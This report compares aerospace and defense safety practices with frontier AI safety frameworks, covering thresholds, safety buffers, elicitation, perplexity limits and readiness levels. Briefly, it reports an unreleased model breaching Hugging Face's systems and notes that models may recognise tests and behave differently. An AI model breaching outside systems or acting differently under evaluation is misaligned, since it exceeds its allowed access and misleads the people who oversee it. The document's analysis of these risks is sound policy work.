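# Aerospace and defense safety practices in frontier AI safety proposals

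## How aerospace assures safety, and how frontier AI developers do

Safety assurance is the work of showing, before people depend on a machine, that it is unlikely to hurt them. Aircraft makers, space agencies and armed forces have practised it for most of a century, and many of their practices have widely known names, such as safety margins, readiness levels, go/no-go gates and independent review. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have adopted much of this vocabulary, as have researchers who study those companies and lawmakers who want to regulate them.

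Aerospace is an appealing model for AI safety because airliners are complicated and one crash can kill hundreds of people, yet crashes are very rare. But an AI company can adopt a safety engineer's terms without adopting the practices. If it writes "defense in depth" into a policy, it may be doing what a safety engineer does under that name, or something much looser, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

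### From requirements to service

Aerospace engineers begin a programme by writing down what the vehicle must do and survive, in terms specific enough for someone else to check. For example, they might require the landing gear to absorb a touchdown at a given weight and rate of descent, whereas "the aircraft shall be safe" would be too vague to check.

Engineers then look for ways the vehicle could hurt people, usually with two methods. They ask how each valve or sensor could fail and trace what would follow (a failure modes and effects analysis). They also start from an accident, such as a loss of steering on landing, and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it (a fault tree). Designers remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, they add a backup or a barrier, then a warning, and rely on the crew to follow a procedure only as a last resort. Each fix becomes a new requirement,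 so the list of requirements grows as the design matures.

The next step is verification, which means proving that the product meets each requirement. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists four methods. Analysis predicts behaviour from a mathematical model, generally when no hardware exists yet. Inspection is a visual check, for example that the red flag on the arming pin reads "Remove Before Flight". Demonstration shows a capability without gathering much data, for example by having a pilot reach for every control in a cockpit mock-up. Testing puts the product under controlled conditions with instruments attached, and uses the most resources of the four.

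Part of this work is what NASA calls qualification, in which engineers test the design at the extremes of the environment it will meet to confirm that it works there with the expected margins. They qualify each design once, then put every production unit through a smaller set of acceptance checks for workmanship. In validation, which is separate, engineers try the product under realistic conditions to find out whether it was the right thing to build.

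Under NASA's rules, when a result differs in any way from the expected one, verification should stop while someone writes a discrepancy report and engineers work out whether the product or the procedure was at fault. The project also keeps a matrix that traces every requirement to its result. A requirement that the product fails to meet appears there as a gap, which needs either a fix or a waiver, a recorded and authorised decision to proceed anyway.

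An aerospace programme holds reviews throughout the process, from informal peer reviews to formal readiness reviews with set criteria for entry and success. At the end, it submits its evidence to a certifying authority (for civil aircraft, a government regulator), which audits the evidence and decides whether the design may fly. Some risk always remains, and someone with the authority to do so has to accept it on the organisation's behalf. After the vehicle enters service, operators report defects, accident investigators publish causes, and regulators can order every owner of an aircraft type to inspect or replace a part. The resulting record of failures is a large part of why the next design's calculations deserve trust.

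### How a frontier model is made

Frontier developers work in a different order. They begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and a grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to favour whatever scored well. Staff then use the model inside the company, and the company later releases it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

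Engineers specify a wing before they build it, but AI developers train a model without specifying its abilities in advance and then measure what it can do. Evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do) is therefore partly a way to discover its abilities. This weakens hazard analysis, since engineers can only trace the consequences of abilities they know about. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the obstacle to making its safety documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

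A frontier AI model can also become dangerous earlier in development than an aircraft, because it can act before it is finished. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since concluded that responsible frontier training rules out live internet access.

Copies of a model's weights are exact, unlike airframes built to the same design, so acceptance checks for manufacturing defects such as a badly drilled hole would find little. This gives AI developers an advantage, but probably a smaller one than it seems, because they release new models every few months and each is in effect a new design that has to be qualified again.

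### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A summit in Seoul in May 2024 spread the practice from a few companies to the wider industry. Sixteen companies pledged there to publish such a policy, and the UK and South Korean governments jointly announced the pledge.

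In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They also agreed to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that its residual risk, which remains after all safeguards are in place, stayed below the threshold. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

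Most developers now express those thresholds as capabilities. A developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible route from the AI system to a catastrophe. The most common routes are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Evaluators then test the model against the threshold and try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and someone senior decides whether work continues.

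OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds: High, for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capability that could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the requirement for safeguards during development applied. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

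By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks. METR compared them and listed nine common elements, only three of which appear in all twelve.

| Element | What the developer commits to | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Naming the abilities that would call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protecting the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Restricting access to, and misuse of, dangerous abilities | 12 |
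| Conditions for halting deployment | Holding a model back until safeguards are ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stopping development until safeguards are ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Evaluating in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Saying when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
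| Updating | Revising the policy periodically | 12 |

METR counted only whether each element is present, which is a low bar. Even by that standard, only seven of the twelve developers promise full elicitation, though all twelve promise safeguards and some form of oversight. An evaluation without full elicitation resembles a load test stopped early.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave low scores to the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score only 54%, which is triple the median. Much of the problem is that commitments are vague, which makes it hard to predict what a company will decide or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word.

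Both surveys date from December 2025, and the documents have changed since. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that date largely from 2023. The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. Both still let the developer decide where to set the thresholds.

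### Where the borrowed ideas come from

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, developers must show that they meet it, and outside bodies inspect at the start and again later. In AI, the paper finds mainly self-governance, in which a loosely defined condition may lead to a loosely defined response.

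Aviation is one of the four industries in that comparison, and AI proposals borrow just as widely. Some of the practices they borrow do come from aerospace or defense. Readiness levels come from NASA, go/no-go polls from rocket launches, design assurance levels from the certification of aircraft electronics and software, and tiered risk acceptance from the US military's system safety standard. Independent technical authority, in which the engineers responsible for requirements are not also responsible for cost or schedule, comes mostly from NASA and the US Navy.

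Other practices come partly or wholly from outside aerospace. Safety margins are used throughout structural engineering, though aircraft designers keep them thin to save weight and so have to check them rigorously. Defense in depth began as a military term, but nuclear engineers gave it its safety meaning, and AI developers mostly use it in the sense that comes from computer security. Safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) developed largely in British nuclear and offshore oil regulation. The AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023 are modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and the rules for guarding model weights come from cybersecurity.

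Policy proposals combine practices from several fields. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, takes its hazard scale from the Department of Energy's nuclear categories and from biosafety levels, its resident federal examiners from the supervision of banks and nuclear plants, and its rules for military AI from weapons testing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start from the model of the industry-funded body that oversees Wall Street, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported in July 2026. These origins matter because each practice depends on certain assumptions. A laboratory needs to know which pathogen it is holding to choose a biosafety level, and engineers need a measured load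 to set a structural margin.

### Four supports

A practice can change its details and remain the same practice. Nobody expects an AI company to own a vibration table. What has to survive the move is whatever allowed the practice to stop a dangerous machine, and that comes down to four supports:

- a stated requirement, specific enough that a check against it can fail;
- a validated model, or a record of past failures, that links the evidence to the requirement;
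- an authority able to stop the work whatever the schedule;
- money and time sized to the checking.

For example, a metal bracket might hold a heavy piece of equipment to an aircraft's frame. Its designers expect a pull of at most 10 kilonewtons in service, roughly the weight of a small car. The bracket must hold 1.5 times that, 15 kilonewtons, without breaking. (The factor of 1.5 is customary for aircraft structure; the other figures are invented.) If the bracket's narrowest section measures 50 square millimetres, the stress there at 15 kilonewtons is 15,000 ÷ 50 = 300 newtons per square millimetre. The alloy can bear at least 400, so the calculation predicts that the bracket will not break below 20 kilonewtons.

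The figure of 400 comes from tests in which metallurgists pulled apart many samples of the alloy to establish what nearly all of it will bear. Generations of engineers have checked calculations made with the formula against parts that broke. So when technicians pull a sample bracket to 20 kilonewtons and it holds, they learn something about every bracket of that design.

Now suppose the sample breaks at 14. The responsible engineer refuses to sign and the bracket does not fly, even if delivery is a week away. Anyone who still wants to fly it has to grant a waiver under their own name. The programme can continue after the refusal because its budget includes money for spare brackets, a test rig and a redesign.

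The pull test can still be carried out if any one of these supports is missing, but it does less to assure safety. Without the requirement, a figure of 14 kilonewtons doesn't show whether the bracket is strong enough. If the evidence isn't linked to the requirement, a good result covers one bracket on one afternoon and is little guide to the thousandth flight in the cold. If nobody has the authority to act on a bad result, it is recorded and nothing changes. If there isn't enough money, somebody replaces the test with a cheaper calculation. NASA warns that verification can significantly affect a project's cost and schedule, and expects funding, facilities and skilled people to be ready before the checks begin.

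Aerospace organisations sometimes fail this test too. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against flying in the cold, because seals in the boosters had shown damage on earlier flights. They had read the failure record correctly but had no power to stop the launch. Managers overrode them, and seven people died. The four supports describe aerospace practice when it works, which is presumably what AI developers mean to borrow.

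The supports also differ in how hard they are to get. A company can write a requirement, appoint an authority or fund the checking as soon as it decides to, but a validated model that turns an evaluation score into a chance of catastrophe takes research, and probably some failures to learn from. The Seoul pledge is uneven in the same way. In AGORA's copy, the signatories accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and they undertake to withhold a model in the extreme case, though each company decides for itself when that applies. They promise "sufficient resources" without defining what is sufficient. They address the link between evidence and requirement by promising to keep investing in better ways to assess risks, define thresholds and judge whether mitigations work.

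## Safety margins below capability thresholds

The bracket in the last example had to hold 1.5 times the strongest pull its designers expected. Engineers call that multiplier a factor of safety. AI developers have tried to build a similar gap, usually called a buffer or an alert threshold, into their policies so that they get a warning before a model becomes dangerous.

### Factor and margin

American rules for airliners begin with the limit load, which the Federal Aviation Administration's *Code of Federal Regulations* defines as the maximum load expected in service. The structure must carry the ultimate load, which is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, without failing. For transport aircraft, section 25.303 (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies a different one. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the code, still listed that section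 in July 2026.

The margin of safety is whatever strength remains after a part has met this requirement:

margin of safety = failure load ÷ (factor of safety × limit load) − 1

A part with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons has an ultimate load of 1.5 × 100 = 150 kilonewtons. If the part fails at 165 kilonewtons, its margin is 165 ÷ 150 − 1 = 0.10. Its strength is 65% above the worst load it should ever meet, but the margin counts only the strength beyond the 1.5 factor of safety. A part that failed at exactly 150 kilonewtons would have a margin of zero and still pass, while a negative margin means that the design has to change.

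Space agencies take the same approach with somewhat different numbers. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum factors, and a project may go below them only if an adequate engineering risk assessment justifies it. The usual factor for metal structures is 1.4. The factor for glass is much higher because its strength is harder to predict.

The safety factor has to cover gusts stronger than anyone planned for and sheet metal that is slightly thin but still within the tolerance on the drawing. It also has to cover parts that end up weaker than the analysis assumed, because a spacecraft can have tens of thousands of structural parts and analysts simplify.

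### Why 0.10 means something

Engineers can calculate a safety margin because load and strength are measured in the same unit. They can rely on that margin because they have also measured how much loads vary from flight to flight and how much strength varies from part to part.

Suppose that the highest load in an aircraft's life averages 100 kilonewtons across a fleet, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a part's strength averages 165, with a standard deviation of 7. (These figures are invented, and real analyses treat extremes more carefully.) The gap between strength and load then averages 65, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 7²), or about 8.6. The part fails only if the gap falls more than seven standard deviations below its average, which practically never happens if both quantities follow a bell curve. If the standard deviations were instead 30 and 40, with the same averages,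 the gap would have a standard deviation of 50, and a fall of only 1.3 standard deviations would cause failure. The part would break in about one aircraft in ten, although the margin on paper would still be 0.10.

A safety factor of 1.5 would be worth much less without reliable estimates of the loads, so standards for structural factors come with conditions about measurement. ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2009), a European standard replaced by a 2019 revision, assumes that engineers have found the limit loads by recognised methods, "including their scatter". The Code of Federal Regulations requires aircraft makers to validate their methods of calculating loads by measuring loads in flight, unless they can show that the methods are already reliable.

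### Buffers, alerts and the benefit of the doubt

In the AI version of a safety margin, the capability threshold corresponds to the failure load and the model's ability to the applied load. The developer wants to know that a model is approaching the threshold before the model reaches it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, tried to quantify this margin. The company would design its tests to trigger somewhat below the dangerous level of capability, leaving what it called a safety buffer. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computation spent on training with improvements in training efficiency. It would also repeat them every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without further large-scale training.

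Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a looser schedule. It required full testing only if a preliminary check found the model "notably more capable" than the last model fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The official responsible for the policy could also order a full test at their discretion. Testers then had to show that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but the policy gave no figure for how far that was. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

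Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. In its 2024 framework, it aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but in the 2025 versions it promised only regular testing. It still runs "early warning" evaluations, each with an alert threshold. An alert means that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. This rightly ties the size of the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level to the testing schedule.

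Researchers outside the companies have asked for wider safety margins. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has called for thresholds with "adequate margins of safety". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed setting thresholds orders of magnitude apart. That spacing would allow for a large measurement error, provided that the quantity being measured is defined.

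A different approach, called precautionary classification, is to treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if testers could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it, apply the stronger safeguards, and test the model against the next threshold up.

OpenAI has used the same approach at least twice. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for its unreleased model Astra.

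Precautionary classification is probably the most useful of these AI versions, because it does not require a unit of measurement. Structural engineers do something similar when they give a part no credit for undemonstrated strength. But precautionary classification gives a warning only if the doubt arises early. With Astra, OpenAI announced the doubt on 7 August and the finding itself 25 days later, on 1 September. The model already existed by then, although safeguards at the Critical level are required during development. OpenAI also decides for itself what evidence is enough to rule out a capability.

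### No common unit

Nobody can calculate a margin of safety for a biological weapons threshold, because the threshold isn't a number that a test score can be subtracted from. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Evaluators would have to compare that description with a collection of scores, perhaps 70% on a set of laboratory questions.

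A fourfold increase in effective compute is as definite as a factor of 1.5, but it is harder to use as a safety margin. Engineers multiply a load by 1.5 and compare the result with a strength in the same unit. Effective compute describes what went into training, whereas a capability threshold describes what someone could do with the finished model. To set a margin below the threshold in effective compute, a developer would have to know how much closer each fourfold increase brings a model to it, and that could differ between biology and hacking.

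Anthropic measured improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar months because, it said, it did not yet have a metric to estimate their effect more precisely.

That policy came closest to setting a real margin in its thresholds for automating AI research. The lower of the two thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would consider both thresholds ruled out as long as a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, which was doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours, without help. Hours of human work are a usable unit, since testers can time people on the same tasks. But the threshold is a job, which includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a project has gone wrong. Without a measurement of how long the tasks a model can complete must be before it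 can do that job, the company has to judge how far the checkpoint is from the threshold.

More than one company has this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but these still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

### Scores that come out too low

Testers can report only the capabilities they managed to draw out of a model. If they wrote poor prompts, allowed too few attempts or left out tools that a determined user would have, the score understates what the model can do. The gap widens if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

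Tests on an alloy err both high and low, so testing more samples brings the average closer to the true value. Under-elicitation lowers a model's capability score, so repeating the same weak test gives a consistent underestimate. This is unsafe because the score corresponds to the load on a structure, and underestimating the load makes the safety margin look larger than it is.

Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed the safety margin qualitatively, by requiring testers to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This requirement is sensible because it covers enhancements outsiders may add after release as well as those the testers tried. However, testers must still judge how large an advance can be before it counts as surprising.

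Aircraft makers had a similar problem with their load calculations, which the rule about flight measurement addressed. An AI developer could do something comparable by checking how much more users had got from an old model after a year than testers had before its release. Comparisons across many models would show the typical shortfall and how much it varies, and the developer could add that shortfall to the buffer. However, the next model might not behave like earlier ones.

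### Growth between tests

The capabilities of frontier models as a group change by half between one test and the next, unlike the strength of a metal part between inspections. The buffer therefore has to cover whatever a developer adds before it tests again.

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are slower, with *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) giving a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80% success rate and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) giving roughly four months.

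If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in three months.

| Doubling time | Growth over three months | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 1.7 times | about 2.8 times |
| 89 days | about 2.0 times | about 4.1 times |

When Anthropic moved from three months to six, the growth that its buffer had to cover on these rates therefore rose from between 1.7 and 2.0 times to between 2.8 and 4.1 times. (The compute trigger could bring a test forward, so this is the longest gap and not the typical one.)

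The same arithmetic can set an alert threshold, at least when capability is measured in hours. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks, and its testers typically draw out only two-thirds of a model's true horizon. Both figures are invented. True ability may then be 1.5 times the score, and with an 89-day doubling time it may double before the next test three months later. The alert threshold must therefore be 40 ÷ (1.5 × 2.0), or about 13 hours. With tests every six months, it must be 40 ÷ (1.5 × 4.1), or about 6.5 hours. The corresponding factors of safety are about 3 and 6, far above the 1.5 used for aircraft, and neither includes an allowance for scatter.

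I wouldn't want a developer to adopt those numbers as they stand.

 

The growth rates behind these margins are rough. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as helpful to someone making a pathogen. A single model release can also bring several months of average growth at once.

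Capabilities could also start to grow faster. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If growth does accelerate, a buffer based on past growth would be too small.

### Perplexity as a shared scale

Pachocki (2026) made that forecast in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argued on 22 November that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common unit for comparing models. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Greek outlet Infocom reported that, under this plan, developers would have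 to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a set capability threshold. Perplexity and other evaluations would help define the thresholds. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve. The post did not specify who would enforce the plan.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it has narrowed the choice to ten equally likely tokens, its perplexity is 10. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is also better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. A later model, at about 0.76,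 began to solve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the later model.

Developers can measure perplexity continuously during pre-training, without waiting for the next scheduled test or devising clever prompts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called it a natural metric to track and set limits around. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, thought limits on perplexity would be much better than limits on compute alone, because much of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

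Perplexity per token isn't yet a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 600. If one divides the passage into 600 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard.

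Differences in test data are harder to remove. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Microsoft has run its own base model on OpenAI's test set and obtained 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). So companies can compare models if they share a test set, but Microsoft's AI chief says that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

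A more serious objection is that perplexity covers only pre-training, so it avoids the difficulty of elicitation largely by leaving out the stages of development in which elicitation matters. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. (The scores may be slightly off, because OpenAI changed how it splits text during that period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact.) A limit on perplexity would have detected almost none of that progress.

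Developers could also game it. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities people care about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but conceded that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Both agreed that a limit covering only pre-training would not be enough.

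It is also unclear where the failure point lies. Engineers know that a part fails at 165 kilonewtons because they have tested such parts until they broke. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. The top of that range is 0.06 below the score of the model that began solving open mathematics problems, a smaller gap than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't map directly onto tasks and that the lowest achievable value is unknown. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

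## Readiness levels from NASA to machine learning

Before engineers calculate a margin for a part, they need to know whether anyone has proven the technology behind it. NASA grades this with technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a newly observed principle to 9 for a system that has worked on a real mission.

Stan Sadin of NASA devised the readiness scale in the 1970s. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* dates its introduction to the 1980s, when it had seven levels. The nine levels in use today follow *Technology Readiness Levels*, a short NASA white paper by Mankins (1995).

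### What moves a technology up

At Level 1, researchers might measure how the strength of a new fibre changes with temperature. By Level 3 they have shown in a laboratory that the effect they want to use is real, and by Level 4 the basic components work together on a bench, perhaps with simulated inputs.

Levels 5 and 6 require tests in a relevant environment. Mankins's example for Level 5 is a new solar cell material. Engineers build it into an actual array, connect the power supplies and supporting structure, and test it in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. His example for Level 6 is a radiator that cools a spacecraft with droplets of liquid. A working model has to fly in space, because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether the radiator works. A relevant environment is therefore one that reproduces the conditions that determine whether a technology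 works, which a chamber on the ground can do for the solar array but not for the radiator.

Level 7 is a demonstration in space of a prototype at or near full scale. At Level 8 the actual system has passed its qualification tests, usually the most expensive step, and at Level 9 it has worked on a mission. Projects sometimes skip the Level 7 demonstration. Mankins would normally reserve it for technology that is both critical to the mission and relatively risky.

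### A minimum level for weapons

The US Defense Department often started weapon programmes before the technology was ready. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, proposed readiness levels as a remedy. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) examined 23 technologies from six successful companies and five weapon programmes. Products whose key technologies were at Levels 6 to 8 at launch met, or were on course to meet, their cost, schedule and performance goals. Defense programmes that accepted technologies at Level 5 or below had significant overruns and delays. The Army's "brilliant" antiarmor submunition began development with key technologies at Levels 2 and 3. Its cost grew by 88% and its schedule slipped by 62%.

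The way GAO gathered this evidence weakens it. GAO chose the companies because they were known for success, and all their technologies fell into the mature group, so good management could explain both the maturity and the results. Managers also graded their own technologies in retrospect, when many already knew how the project had gone.

GAO recommended that technologies reach the equivalent of readiness Level 7 before the Defense Department commits to developing a weapon. Sullivan (2007), a GAO director, restated this as Level 7 before Milestone B, the decision that starts full development. The department's own standard was Level 6.

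The companies' managers could also refuse immature technology, and GAO wanted defense managers to be able to do the same. Funding made this harder. The Defense Department typically funded its research organisations only up to Level 5, while weapon programmes had much larger budgets, so a technology often had to join a programme early to get the money to mature.

### What a readiness level leaves out

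The readiness scale does not measure hazard. A nuclear missile that has completed its test flights and entered service is a mature technology, and it is dangerous because it works as designed.

A readiness level also leaves out the difficulty of integration, since engineers usually grade technologies one at a time and two mature parts can still interfere with each other. It doesn't give the likelihood of success either, because it records only what engineers have already shown. Two technologies at Level 4 can have very different chances of reaching Level 5. The Navy wanted a new weapon ejection system for its Virginia class submarine, but the technology did not mature as expected and managers went back to an existing system. Even a mature technology may not be worth having. Jaguar's vehicle team turned down night vision at Level 8 because it cost too much. MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels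 (TRLs)* tells users to supplement the levels with expert judgement.

### The machine learning version

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) produced the most detailed adaptation for AI in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They considered NASA's full process excessive for most software, but thought that machine learning teams rushed from a promising model to deployment. Their scale adds a Level 0 for theory and keeps the numbers 1 to 9, though the levels don't exactly match NASA's.

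| Level | NASA, 1995 | Machine learning, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Idea with sound mathematics |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Application formulated | Proof of principle in simulated conditions |
| 3 | Proof of concept in analysis and laboratory | Prototype-quality code |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Proof of concept on real data |
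| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Handover from research to product teams |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | Product-quality code |
| 7 | Prototype works in space | Integration with existing systems |
| 8 | Actual system qualified | Final form tested under expected conditions |
| 9 | Actual system proven on a mission | Deployment and monitoring |

Each level ends in a gated review, where reviewers either pass the technology to the next level or list the tasks that remain. The panel changes as the work matures. At Level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, and engineers join at Level 3. At Level 8 everyone with a stake in the product is represented, and the panel checks every requirement against its evidence. That review ends in a decision on whether and when to deploy.

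The team keeps a card for each technology, recording its level, owners, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. One example card describes a Level 4 system that helps pathologists inspect brain tissue and classifies the five main brain cancers with more than 97% accuracy. According to the card, a human expert must take part, and a change of imaging source would require retraining the whole model. A product manager who saw only the accuracy figure might install the system in a hospital with different scanners.

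Technologies can also move to a lower level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A team may find a gap when it combines components, or a review panel may send a component back. Any change to a deployed component requires a switchback to Level 7 or earlier. The component then has to pass the reviews again, not just go through more training.

A system's level is that of its least mature part. If a model is at Level 7 but the software that supplies its data is at Level 4, the system is at Level 4. This rule stops a team from hiding a weak component behind a strong one, but it does not solve the integration problem. Lavin and colleagues describe a recycling app made mostly of components that other projects had already validated. A slight decline in its first vision model's performance could go unnoticed until an unusual image arrived and the whole app failed.

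The readiness levels for machine learning include a risk score for each requirement, equal to the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value, a whole number from 1 to 10. A 5% chance of failure in a component with a value of 8 scores 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The score may help a team decide what to test first, but it is a poor measure of hazard. Even if the team used "value" to stand for harm, a catastrophe could score at most ten times as high as an equally likely nuisance.

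The two scales also define Level 9 differently. On NASA's scale, a system reaches it by succeeding on a mission, but in the machine learning version, a system reaches it once it is in use and its owners monitor it, even if it has no record of success in service.

### Finding meteors

One of the paper's examples is a NASA project that uses hundreds of ordinary security cameras to record meteors. Scientists used to collect the hard disks and sort the streaks of light by hand. In 2017 a team set out to automate the work.

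At Level 1 the team studied what else the night-sky cameras picked up, including satellites, aircraft lights and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At Levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole system, from camera to result, so that reviewers could critique it. At Level 4 it trained models on difficult real data, and a panel of researchers, engineers, astronomers and product managers pointed out that the data were unbalanced and advised the team to compare its results with existing methods.

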